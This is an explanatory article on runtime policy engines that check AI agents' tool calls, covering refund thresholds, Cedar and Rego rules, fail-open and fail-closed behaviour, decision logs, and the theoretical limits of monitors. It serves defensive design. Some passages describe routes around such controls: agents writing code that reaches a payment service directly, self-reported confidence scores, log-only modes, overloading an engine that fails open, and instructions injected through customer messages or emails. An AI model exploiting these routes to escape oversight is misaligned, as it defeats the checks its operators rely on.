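# Runtime governance of AI decisions: policy engines, thresholds and automated escalation

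## What a runtime check on an automated decision is

A runtime check is software that examines an AI system's chosen action before it happens. The check allows the action, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. Organisations use these checks where an AI system can issue refunds, move money, change records or send messages, because a mistake there causes harm as soon as the action runs.

Most of the systems concerned are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools, such as a database lookup, an email sender or a payment service. In most agents a language model chooses the actions, but it produces only text. Ordinary software has to read that text, recognise in it a request, for example, to call the refund tool with a certain amount, and make the call. A runtime check takes place after the model produces the text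 and before the software makes the call. The principle, as Sharma and Shah (2026) put it in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, is that a system should treat the model's outputs as proposals and never as commands.

### One refund from request to log entry

In one hypothetical example, a shop's customer-service agent may pay refunds below $100 by itself, but a person must confirm larger ones. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, gave this example in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. The interviewer had asked him for a real case, so the example illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that it works. A customer of this shop might report a broken lamp that cost $60 and ask for the money back.

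1. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes an action: call the refund tool, for this order, for $60, to the card that paid. The proposed action includes those exact arguments. No money has moved.
2. The enforcement point, which is the place in the software where the action waits, catches the call and passes its details to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine, which compares proposed actions with written rules, finds that $60 lies below the threshold of $100 and returns "allow".
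4. The enforcement point releases the call and the refund tool pays.
5. The software writes the proposal, the decision and the result to a log.

If the lamp had cost $240, the policy engine would have returned "escalate" at the third step. The enforcement point would then have kept holding the call while a reviewer, the person who approves or refuses escalated actions, looked at the case. Another rule might return "deny" outright, for instance when the agent proposes to send the money to a card that did not pay for the order. Other authors divide the outcomes differently. Basu lists "flag or confirm" separately from "escalate". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses pass, steer and block, where "steer" covers both a pause for human approval and a hint that the engine inserts into the agent's context. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments,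 and its lead author works at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine.

The check ends with a log entry, which is important for auditing. Kaptein and colleagues want each entry to record the agent's identity, the path (the ordered record of the steps taken so far), the proposed action, the engine's score and decision, and the version of the rules then in force. With this information, an auditor can rerun the decision and get the same answer.

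AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made a policy engine for agents available to all its customers on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, an AWS tutorial, uses the example of a refund tool with a $1,000 limit. The reader sends two test requests, and the engine allows a refund of $500 and denies one of $2,000. It also denies any action that no rule permits. The tutorial has no third outcome, so a shop that wanted to hold the $2,000 refund for a person would have to add that step itself.

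Even a rule this simple has to be more precise than everyday speech. Basu assigns refunds below $100 to the agent and those above $100 to a person, but doesn't assign a refund of exactly $100 to either. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language customers use to write these rules, states a requirement of "$500 or less" but implements it with a test for amounts under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails the test even though it meets the requirement.

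### An instruction in the prompt stops nothing

The shop could instead write the rule into the prompt, the text that the language model receives before it starts work, telling it to ask a person before refunding more than $100. This is easy to do and often works. But Kaptein and colleagues argue that an instruction only changes which paths the agent is likely to take. If the agent proposes the $240 refund anyway, because it has misread the rule or a customer's message has persuaded it, the refund goes out.

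*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a refund policy that agents received only as guidance. They had to offer a 30-day extension, then a 50% service credit, and could pay a refund of up to $500 only after the customer had declined both. In three differently organised set-ups, with 30 trials each, the agents avoided paying too early in 30, 29 and 26 trials, but made the required credit offer in only 20, 20 and 14. Even 30 clean trials out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten.

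AI agents seem to follow explicit ordering rules more reliably than other conduct rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested models under banking conduct rules and found that agents left to call tools freely almost never broke rules of sequence, such as confirming a customer's identity before disclosing anything, although it had predicted that they would. Of four ways of connecting the model to its tools and rules, three produced no such violation in 144 episodes, and the fourth, in which the model had to search for the relevant part of the manual, produced five. Across all the conduct rules, the violation rate in the main comparison set-up was 9.6%, rising to 11.1% when the model also had a long, harmless memory of the customer. So an organisation can't assume that an agent that follows one rule will follow another.

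In *SOCpilot* (2026), which deals with responses to computer-security incidents, models from different providers received the same policy text but proposed forbidden actions at different rates. A deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same input, then brought the rates close to zero for all of them. The result is narrow because every violation in the official run broke one of two rules that required approval for an action, and missing approval is about the simplest thing for software to detect. The test's other kinds of rule were never triggered.

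The instruction is still useful, because a well-instructed agent proposes fewer actions that the engine must block, and each blocked action interrupts a task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers some evidence that these interruptions are tolerable. In simulated airline and retail customer service, a check outside the model improved compliance while the agents still completed their tasks. A sensible shop would put the $100 rule in both the instruction and the engine, but rely only on the engine to enforce it.

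### Fixed permissions and review after the event

Most companies already have two other controls that resemble a runtime check. One is access permission, a fixed list of who may use which tool. An agent without access to the refund tool cannot pay a refund. Kaptein and colleagues describe permissions as a reduced form of runtime check that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, not the amount, the recipient or the agent's earlier actions. An agent with access to the refund tool can therefore pay $60 or $6,000. A single rule can combine a permission with a runtime check. The AWS example with the $500 limit also requires that the user's name be John, and the engine tests the name and the amount together.

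The other control is review after the event. A person or program goes through the logs, finds that the agent paid $240 without asking, and raises an alarm, but the customer already has the money. Kaptein and colleagues call this the retrospective mode and rank it below checking in advance because it can detect a violation but not prevent one. They concede that it is sometimes the only option. A company that rents an agent from another firm, for example, may receive its logs but have no place to insert a check. Where advance checks are possible, they don't replace later review, because they write the log entries that reviewers read.

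### No way round

Everything above assumes that the call to the refund tool goes through the enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent chooses whether to call the policy engine, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing the engine. A voluntary check still relies on a prompt instruction, because the agent is told to call the engine but nothing stops it from acting if it doesn't.

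To enforce the $100 rule, the shop has to close the other routes to the money. The refund tool must accept calls only from the enforcement point. The agent must not have the password to the payment service, and no other tool, such as one for editing the accounts database, may be able to make the same payment. Agents that can write and run code are the hardest case, since they could write a short program that contacts the payment service directly. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that interception then depends on an assumption about the environment, and they advise either not letting such agents run code freely or confining the code they run. They describe agents in their own reference system as calling Kyvvu's engine before each step. Whether that counts as enforced depends on whether the surrounding software makes the call every time or the agent can skip it.

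The commercial documentation has the same qualification. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the engine will evaluate all agent traffic through the company's gateway, the server that relays the agent's tool calls. This does not cover calls that reach the tool by another route.

When the policy engine breaks down, the enforcement point can either let actions through unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or hold them all, which they call failing closed. Kaptein and colleagues accept only failing closed wherever a regulator requires the guarantee. For the shop, failing closed means no refunds, including the $60 ones, until someone repairs the engine.

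### From the reference monitor to agents

The requirement that nothing may bypass the check is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to keep a malicious user who could write and run his own programs away from other people's data. The panel proposed the reference monitor, described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). This mechanism compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

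His example of failure was a Honeywell computer of the time whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call on the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was absent during the operations that could do harm. The operating system itself could not serve as the check under the third requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test exhaustively.

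Later standards split the mechanism in two. IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997), a draft from the internet's technical standards body, distinguished a policy decision point, where software makes the decision, from a policy enforcement point, where software carries it out. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) uses the same terms for access control in general. There, the enforcement point receives a request and forwards it, the decision point collects any facts it lacks and evaluates the rules, and the enforcement point then permits or refuses access. "Policy engine" is the usual name for the decision point when the requests come from agents.

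The split saves a large organisation from rewriting the same policy for each of its many enforcement points, such as web servers, email programs and remote-access gateways. Basu makes the same case for agents, arguing that when a company changes the software framework its agents run on, only the part that intercepts calls should change, while the rules stay the same. He adds that some frameworks offer no reliable point at which to intercept a call before it runs, so rules cannot be reliably enforced in them.

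Agents brought the old design back because their steps are not fixed in advance. In a conventional refund program, an engineer writes the $100 test into the code just before the payment, and every refund passes through it. In an agent, the language model decides at each step what to do next. Kaptein and colleagues report paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands and that differ for the same task on different days. The engineer cannot know when a payment will come, so the test has to be placed at the tool that every payment must go through. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that schedule machine maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence.

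Anderson's distrust of the program being checked has also returned, for a new reason. A shop has no reason to think its own agent is malicious, but the agent reads text written by strangers, and a customer's message can contain instructions meant for it. The rule language and reference monitor described in *Agenra* (2026) are therefore designed to block forbidden calls even when an agent proposes them deliberately. The paper makes assumptions that Anderson would have recognized: all relevant actions pass through the monitor, nobody can modify the monitor, and the agent can neither change the rules nor issue approvals to itself.

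The violations that worry organisations have changed since the Honeywell machine. Kaptein and colleagues point out that many come from a sequence of actions, none of which is a violation by itself. Reading a confidential record and emailing a customer are each acceptable, but an agent that does one and then the other may leak the record. The $100 rule would miss this kind of violation, since it would approve ten $90 refunds in a row to the same customer.

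## How a policy engine reaches a decision

A policy engine handles one request at a time, using only what is in the request or in records it can look up. The enforcement point therefore first converts the agent's tool call into a fixed format. Cedar, the rule language that AWS uses for agents, gives every request four parts: the principal (whoever is acting), the action, the resource, and the context (a record of everything else). In AWS's refund example, the principal is a logged-in user, the action is the refund tool, the resource is the gateway that relays the call, and the context includes the amount.

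The engine then needs facts that the request lacks. For example, a refund request names a card, but only the order record shows whether that card paid for the order. Next, the engine finds the rules that apply, evaluates their conditions, resolves any conflicts between them and returns a decision, usually with a reason. According to Cedar's documentation, when loading every policy and record would take too many computing resources, the company's software is responsible for selecting the relevant ones for each request. This selection can change the decision, because the engine can't apply a prohibition it didn't receive.

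### One rule, two refunds

A shop could write its $100 rule as follows in Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent. This version also blocks refunds to any card other than the one used to pay for the order.

```rego
package refunds

default decision := {"outcome": "deny", "reason": "no rule applies"}

decision := {"outcome": "allow", "reason": "below 100"} if {
    input.tool == "refund"
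    input.card == data.orders[input.order].card
    input.amount < 100
}

decision := {"outcome": "escalate", "reason": "100 or more"} if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.card == data.orders[input.order].card
    input.amount >= 100
}
```

Here `input` is the request and `data` holds the records that the shop has loaded into the engine. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that a rule gives a name a value if every line in the rule's body is true. Suppose one customer asks for $95 back and another for $140, each to the right card.

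| Test | $95 refund | $140 refund |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the refund tool | true | true |
| The card is the one that paid for the order | true | true |
| The amount is below 100 | true | false |
| The amount is 100 or more | false | true |
| Decision | allow, "below 100" | escalate, "100 or more" |

The enforcement point releases the $95 payment and holds the $140 one for a reviewer. A refund of exactly $100 also goes to a reviewer, because the second rule covers amounts of "100 or more". If the agent names another card, neither rule applies and the engine returns the default, "deny". The same happens if the request has no amount, because in Rego a comparison with a missing value is undefined, and a rule doesn't apply if any line in its body is undefined.

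### When no rule applies

Rego has no fallback unless the author writes one. Without the line that begins with `default`, a refund to the wrong card would produce no decision, and the result would depend on how the enforcement point was programmed. If it blocks only calls marked "deny", the refund goes through. Styra's *Rego Keyword*, a guide from the company where Open Policy Agent began, uses an explicit default so that a missing field leads to a refusal.

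Cedar refuses by default. It has two kinds of policy, permit and forbid, and a request that no permit policy covers gets Deny. The shop's rule for small refunds would be short:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 100 };
```

With this policy alone, the $95 refund gets Allow and the $140 refund gets Deny, because Cedar has no third outcome. Cedar also returns a list of the policies that determined the decision. The list contains the permit policy for the $95 refund and is empty for the $140 refund, since no policy applied. The shop could program the enforcement point to ask a person whenever a denial comes with an empty list, but reviewers would then also receive every request that nobody foresaw, because those denials come with an empty list too.

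A second permit policy would work better, covering refunds of $100 or more only when the context includes a reviewer's approval. The first request for $140 then fails, the enforcement point sends it to a reviewer, and a second request with the approval attached succeeds. The enforcement point has to attach the approval itself, because an agent that could attach it could approve its own refunds.

### When two rules disagree

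Suppose the shop adds a rule that denies refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, and a customer with such an account asks for $95. In the Rego policy above, the small-refund rule gives "allow" and the new rule gives "deny". A Rego rule of this kind can have only one value, so Open Policy Agent returns an error rather than choosing the stricter answer. An enforcement point that treats errors as refusals will still refuse the refund, but the log will show a software fault instead of a denial based on the fraud investigation.

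Conflicts like this can stay hidden. Styra's *eval_conflict_error* describes a policy with two rules for finding a user's first name. One reads it from its own field, and the other takes the first word of the full name. Both give the same answer for most users, so the policy may work for months or years before it fails on a user whose first name is recorded as Johan and whose full name is John Doe. The remedy is to write conditions that can't both be true. In the shop's case, both refund rules would need an extra line that excludes accounts under investigation.

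Rego also has an `else` keyword, which makes the engine try rules in order and stop at the first match. This removes the conflict but makes the order matter. In Open Policy Agent's own example, the first rule allows a superuser to do anything and the second denies administrative actions from external networks. A superuser on an external network can still perform administrative actions, because the engine never reaches the second rule. The shop would have to put its fraud rule first and make sure nobody later moved it. A third approach, which avoids both problems, is to have each prohibition add a message to a set of reasons for refusal, and one final rule allow the refund only if the set is empty.

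In Cedar, any forbid policy that applies overrides every permit policy, whatever their order. Cedar's documentation gives an example in which one policy lets a user, Jane, do anything with a photo, and another forbids everyone except the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and belongs to Kevin, so Cedar therefore returns Deny when Jane asks to view it, and lists the forbid policy as the reason. The designers chose this rule so that a person can read a forbid policy and rely on it without studying the permit policies, including any written later.

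AWS reports that it has proved, by automated reasoning, that Cedar denies by default, that forbid overrides permit, and that the order of policies doesn't affect the decision. The proof covers how the engine combines policies, but not whether a customer's policy expresses what the customer meant. AWS's own refund example would satisfy all three properties despite its error at exactly $500.

### When a rule fails

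A policy can also fail to give an answer, for example because it refers to an attribute that the customer's record lacks. Cedar skips such a policy and decides using the others. The designers considered denying the request instead, but rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse every request when someone added a faulty 101st.

Skipping a failed permit policy is harmless, since the request then has one fewer way to succeed. Skipping a failed forbid policy is more dangerous. If the fraud rule reads a field that is missing from some accounts, Cedar skips the rule for those accounts, and the permit policy for small refunds allows the $95 refund. Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, so the enforcement point can refuse the request when a forbid policy is on the list, but someone has to program this. For important prohibitions, the shop could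 also put the condition into the permit policy, allowing refunds only where the account record shows that no investigation is open, so that a missing field would stop the refund.

Rego has a similar weakness. By default, when one of its built-in functions fails, the result is undefined and evaluation continues. Open Policy Agent's documentation shows how this can disable a prohibition. In its example, a rule refuses users from unlisted locations and uses a text-formatting function to put the user's name in the message. If the request has no name, the function fails and the rule doesn't refuse the user, even if the location is unlisted. A newer way of composing messages inserts a placeholder for the missing name, so the refusal still applies. Companies can also switch on a strict mode that stops evaluation with an error when a built-in function fails.

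Some mistakes produce no error. The documentation warns about a rule that is meant to check that no application on a list is a bitcoin miner, but actually checks that at least one application is not a miner. A list with one miner and one web server therefore passes. A shop that made the same mistake when excluding gift cards from refunds would approve a refund for an order containing a gift card and a lamp.

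### Four inputs

Kaptein and colleagues describe all such rules with one general form. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity with its registered details, P is the path so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ is shared state, meaning facts the engine keeps about all the organisation's agents together. The result is the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. For most practical rules it's simply 0 or 1, and where an organisation has many rules, the engine combines their results into a single score. The function has to be deterministic, so a language model that judges the action can't be the policy. Kaptein and colleagues treat a call to such a model as one more step in the path.

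The proposed action s has two parts, its type τ (such as "refund") and its arguments (such as the amount and the card). Fixed access permissions, the reduced form of check, use only the type:

π = 0 if τ is in Allowed(A), and π = 1 otherwise.

Allowed(A) is the list of action types that agent A may use. It doesn't include the path, the arguments or the shared state. AWS's refund policy also tests the amount, but not the path. AWS states that a Cedar policy's result depends only on the principal, action, resource, context and user tags. A decision can therefore depend on earlier refunds only if the enforcement point puts that history, or a stored total, into the context.

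Kaptein and colleagues apply the form to eight example rules and show which ones an engine can settle before a task begins.

| Rule | A violation occurs when | Inputs | Before the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | the agent's software differs from the registered version | A | yes |
| Documentation | its purpose, risk class or owner is missing | A | yes |
| Time restriction | the agent runs outside its permitted hours | A | yes |
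| Personal-data check | it would use personal data without an earlier check for such data | P, s | no |
| Approval required | a high-risk agent acts externally without an earlier human approval | A, P, s | no |
| Data exfiltration | it sends data out after reading sensitive records (graded by sensitivity) | P, s, Σ | no |
| Information barrier | it has used data from one side of a barrier and now involves the other | A, P, s, Σ | no |
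| Execution bounds | the path nears its maximum length (graded) | P | no |

Checking the first three rules only once, at the start, leaves the engine less to do at each step, but two of the results can go out of date. The rule on hours depends on the time as well as the agent, and an agent that starts five minutes before closing time may still be running an hour later. The integrity rule compares a fingerprint of the agent's software with the one on file, but Kaptein and colleagues note that some agents can rewrite their own instructions while they run. The engine would therefore need to repeat both checks during a long task.

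The form helps show what a given product leaves out, but it is an untested proposal, and at least two of its three authors work at Kyvvu. They say the scores from Kyvvu's engine currently indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has calibrated the scores against actual violations, so a score of 0.7 doesn't yet mean a 70% chance of a violation.

### Fixed checks before the user's rules

Cedar ignores the order of policies, but other systems depend on it. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that runs agents on a user's own computer, where they can edit files and execute commands. The authors work at institutions of China's Ministry of Public Security. Their software first rejects malformed calls and then gives each remaining one of three answers (allow, prompt or deny), where "prompt" means asking the user or the surrounding application to confirm. It applies its checks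 in this order:

1. Fixed safety checks deny actions that are unsafe under any settings.
2. If the agent is in read-only mode, any action that could change something is denied.
3. Prohibitions for this particular run deny whatever they match.
4. The rules of the host, the application in which the agent runs, come next, and the first match decides.
5. The rules of the current permission mode follow in the same way.
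6. If nothing has matched, the software prompts where the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allows.

A user's broad rule allowing all shell commands therefore can't switch off the fixed checks or override a prohibition for the current run. It does override the permission mode, which might otherwise have asked for confirmation. Within the host's own rules, a broad "allow" placed above a narrow "deny" keeps the "deny" from taking effect, as with Rego's `else`.

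The last step is the opposite of Cedar's, because a recognised tool runs if no rule mentions it and nobody has marked it for confirmation. Jin and colleagues nonetheless call their procedure conservative and say that ambiguous cases fail closed. If a shop installed a refund tool and forgot to mark it for confirmation, a $140 refund could go through in a mode with no rule about refunds. Jin and colleagues do acknowledge that their system depends on accurate tool descriptions.

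In one example from Jin and colleagues, an agent that answers support tickets may reply to a customer only if its confidence is at least 0.9; otherwise the engine denies the call. The engine applies this limit correctly, but the confidence figure is one of the arguments that the model itself proposes. Jin and colleagues present three such cases as illustrations and do not measure how accurately the software enforces permissions or how much it slows an agent down.

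When Agentao denies a call, it tells the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. This is only an instruction, so any second attempt still has to pass the checks. In unattended runs, such as a nightly report, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the host has to decide beforehand which tools the agent may use. If a run meets a refusal it can't work around, it ends with a visible failure that an operator can investigate.

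### Trying a rule before enforcing it

New rules often block more than expected. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule for a while in a mode that records its decisions without acting on them, and AWS's product has one. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine evaluates a policy marked LOG_ONLY on every real request but leaves it out of the decision. The engine also counts how often the policy would have changed the outcome. AWS says that if this count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

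The count can miss a policy's effect when a customer tests several policies at once, because the engine compares each one only with the policies already in force. Suppose a shop tests one policy that permits refunds as store credit and another that forbids store credit above $50. No policy in force permits store credit, so the engine already denies all of it, and the second policy's count stays at zero. Once the first policy goes live, the second would block store-credit refunds above $50.

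AWS also uses the name LOG_ONLY for a setting of the whole engine. With that setting, the gateway doesn't enforce any of the engine's decisions, even those from policies marked ACTIVE. An administrator who sees the refund limit marked ACTIVE in the list of policies therefore can't tell whether it stops anything. The setting that connects the engine to the gateway must also be ENFORCE.

Policy changes take effect within a few seconds. This delay hardly matters for routine updates, but a shop that lowers its refund limit during a fraud attack will probably pay out a few more refunds under the old limit.

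AWS's *QuickStart* advertises the engine's decisions as deterministic and separate from the agent's code. The product also accepts rules that compare a content filter's confidence score with a limit. For example, a rule can block a message that scores above 0.7 for violence. The comparison is as exact as the refund test, but the decision can still be wrong if the filter's score is inaccurate.

Each check also takes time, but there is little public evidence on how much. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the work at each step grows in proportion to the number of rules, and that checking tens or a few hundred rules should take little time compared with what a language model needs to choose its next action. They base this estimate on the design and list measuring the delay in real use as a next step. An organisation that uses Open Policy Agent can measure the delay itself, because the tool can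 record performance figures with each decision.

### What the decision log holds

Open Policy Agent can write a log entry after each decision. Its *Decision Logs* lists what an entry contains: an identifier for the decision, the version of the policy, the request, the result, the time and the address of the software that sent the request. For the $140 refund, the entry would show the amount, the card, the outcome "escalate", the reason for that outcome and the version of the rule that produced it.

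An auditor rerunning that decision would also need the order record as it stood at that moment, because the rule compared the card with that record. The listed fields don't include such records. The shop can solve this by having the enforcement point look up the card used to pay for the order and send it in the request, which the log keeps. Rules that call outside services have the same problem. Open Policy Agent can save their responses, but it drops them from a log entry that grows too large.

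Protecting privacy can also make the log less complete. A refund request may contain a customer's name or card number, so the shop can configure the engine to erase or replace fields before it sends the log elsewhere. The entry then lists the removed fields. If the card number is removed, an auditor can see that it was removed but can't repeat the comparison. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two levels of record, with decisions and rule versions open to auditors generally and the full content of each step available only for investigating incidents.

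The log may also omit some decisions. The shop can set rules that leave out routine approvals, and if it has capped the number of entries per second, Open Policy Agent discards any above the cap. This is most likely during a burst of refunds, when an investigator would most want the entries. An organisation that uses the log as evidence should avoid such a cap or set it far above its normal traffic.

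A decision entry also doesn't prove what happened next. In LOG_ONLY mode, for example, AWS's engine can record a denial for a refund that the gateway then lets through. Jin and colleagues address this by requiring three entries for every action that runs: the permission decision, the start, and the completion or failure. With all three, an investigator can check that no action began before its decision and that none began after a denial.

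### When the engine does not answer

If the policy engine is unreachable, the enforcement point must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed), and its programmer must have decided which in advance. Kaptein and colleagues call the engine a single point of failure, and advise organisations to run spare copies, monitor them, and set a time limit after which the enforcement point blocks the action. The time limit is necessary because a very slow engine holds up a waiting refund just as a crashed one does.

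Failing open keeps the shop running, but it lets anyone who can overload the engine, perhaps with thousands of requests that agents then pass on, get actions through unchecked. If the engine fails closed, the same overload stops refunds, which is disruptive but recoverable. The shop could choose a different setting for each tool, so that during an outage the agent can still look up orders and delivery dates while every refund waits. This is still risky where the records are sensitive, because nothing would check which customer's records the agent opened.

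The choice can also arise while the engine is working. If the program that copies new orders into the engine breaks down, the Rego rule above can still compare cards for the orders already loaded. For any later order it has no card to compare and defaults to "deny", so those refunds stop. Under pressure to restore service, someone may switch an AWS engine to LOG_ONLY. The refunds resume, but the limit no longer applies to any of them, even though the list of policies still shows the limit as ACTIVE.

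## What a rule can check and what it cannot

A policy engine cannot enforce some requirements even when it is running, its records are complete and its rules contain no mistakes. The basic result comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a study of monitors, which follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. An enforcement point and its policy engine form such a monitor, except that they usually refuse one action and let the agent continue. According to Schneider, this difference doesn't increase the range of policies a monitor can enforce.

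### Safety and liveness

Schneider argues that this range contains only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. "No refund of $100 or more goes out without a reviewer's approval" is a safety property. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

1. A monitor follows one run at a time, a run being everything the program does from start to finish on one occasion. It can therefore enforce a policy only if each run, taken alone, either satisfies or breaks it.
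2. The monitor has no information about later steps. If the steps so far break the policy, it has to stop the program immediately, even if a later step might have put things right, because the program could end before taking that step. An enforceable policy therefore can't let a later step redeem a bad beginning.
3. A monitor that rejects a run has to do so at some particular step. Every run that breaks the policy must therefore contain a step at which the damage is already done.

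Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. The requirement that valid claims eventually lead to refunds doesn't meet them. The agent could always still pay at its next step, so the monitor can never find a violation while the task is running. If the agent ends the task without paying, the monitor can detect the violation but has no action left to refuse.

Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. A monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a customer's money to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can obey this rule by doing nothing. Similarly, the shop's engine can block a refund until the agent has offered store credit, but it can't make the agent offer it.

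Adding a deadline turns a requirement into a safety property but doesn't make it enforceable. "The shop pays every valid claim within 14 days" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment. But a monitor can only stop the agent, which doesn't keep the 14 days from passing. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. The shop would need a timer that alerts a person, or a separate program that makes the payment.

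Many useful rules lie within the limit, including rules about sequences. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. He expresses the rule as an automaton, a machine that moves between states as steps occur. It starts in the state "no file read", where every step is acceptable. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", where the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. A stateful check like this could catch the agent that reads a confidential record and then emails a customer.

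### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than refuse actions can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analysed edit automata, monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Such a monitor can report to the program that its actions have succeeded while holding them back, then carry them all out once the sequence is complete, much as databases handle transactions.

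Suppose a policy requires a program that takes any action to write an audit record eventually. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this, because the program might still write the record later. An edit automaton holds back every action until the program writes the record, then releases them together. If the program never writes it, none of the actions takes effect, so the policy still holds.

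Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be sound, so that everything it releases obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it doesn't alter runs that already obey. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a success. They prove that edit automata can enforce every safety property that a program can check and that permits doing nothing, and also some liveness properties. The method works if an acceptable run keeps returning to points where everything so far obeys the policy. It fails for some other requirements, such as that a program eventually close every file it opens. A program can meet this requirement while always opening the next file before closing the last one. Some file is then always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the program's actions.

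The method also fails for actions that have to reach the outside world to be useful. A monitor can't simulate sending an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to allow it. This matters a great deal for agents, whose payments and messages are mostly of this kind. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a check placed before irreversible actions enforces only safety properties, and so strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The check can't enforce this rule, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Letting the check substitute a different action doesn't make any more policies enforceable.

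A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the tool. If the shop provides a single tool that pays the refund and sends the confirmation email, the agent can't skip the email, but the shop then has to handle cases where the email fails.

### Requirements about many decisions

A monitor that follows one run at a time also can't enforce requirements on a whole set of runs, such as "the mean response time over all runs is below one second". One slow run doesn't show whether the system meets this target, because the other runs may be fast enough to keep the mean below one second. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call such requirements hyperproperties and present a general theory of them in *Hyperproperties*.

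Equal treatment of customers is often a requirement of this kind. Suppose the shop wants to refuse requests from two groups at the same rate, but it refuses 50 of 1,000 requests from one group and 200 of 1,000 from the other. Each of the 200 refusals may follow correctly from a written rule, so an engine that examines one decision at a time would not detect the difference in rates.

Blocking more actions never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty, which depends on the system's whole set of possible behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for which it picks. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But if the first two options are blocked, the output always reveals the secret. Similarly, a new fraud rule could be sensible in every case it applies to and still raise one group's refusal rate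 far above another's.

The shop could keep a running count of refusals by group, and the engine could check whether the refusal rates so far differ by more than, say, five percentage points. But if the next refusal would push the difference past that limit, the engine could stay within it only by approving a refund that the other rules forbid. It would also need each customer's group, which a refund request would not otherwise include. The counts are therefore more useful for reviewing the log and revising the rules than as a condition on individual refunds.

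In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in agents that handle private information. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Two weeks might have identical free slots, but one contains an ordinary meeting and the other a confidential job interview. If the assistant offers different slots in the two weeks because of the interview, its choice leaks information, even though every slot it offers is free.

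Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations, because each run is acceptable by itself. A monitor could block every message once the assistant has read why a slot is busy, but it would also block many harmless messages. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. A tester who does compare them needs many runs and gets only statistical evidence, because a language model's output varies even when nothing relevant has changed. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews formal methods for stating and monitoring requirements that involve multiple runs.

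### A policy for each request

Even where a requirement is a safety property, someone has to write the rule. This is feasible for a shop's refund agent because its purpose is fixed. A general assistant does whatever its user asks, so the right rule depends on the request. Sending money is right if the user asked it to refund someone, but theft if the user asked it to summarise an inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine, built at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that creates a new policy for every request.

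Before the agent starts, a language model called the policy generator receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy, and a second call to the model checks and corrects the draft. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can't influence this policy, because the generator never reads the email.

The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls. It can require calls to follow an order, and it can allow alternatives, repetition, and interleaved steps from independent subtasks. It can also save the result of one call and use short Python functions to check the arguments of a later call against it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy stops the agent from paying before reading the list of invoices, from paying another company, and from paying an amount that isn't on the invoice.

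Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, the generator permits the agent to fetch the page and leaves a gap in the policy. Sapien fills the gap with a further policy once the page arrives. Some conditions need judgement, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language-model judge, whose answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy permits.

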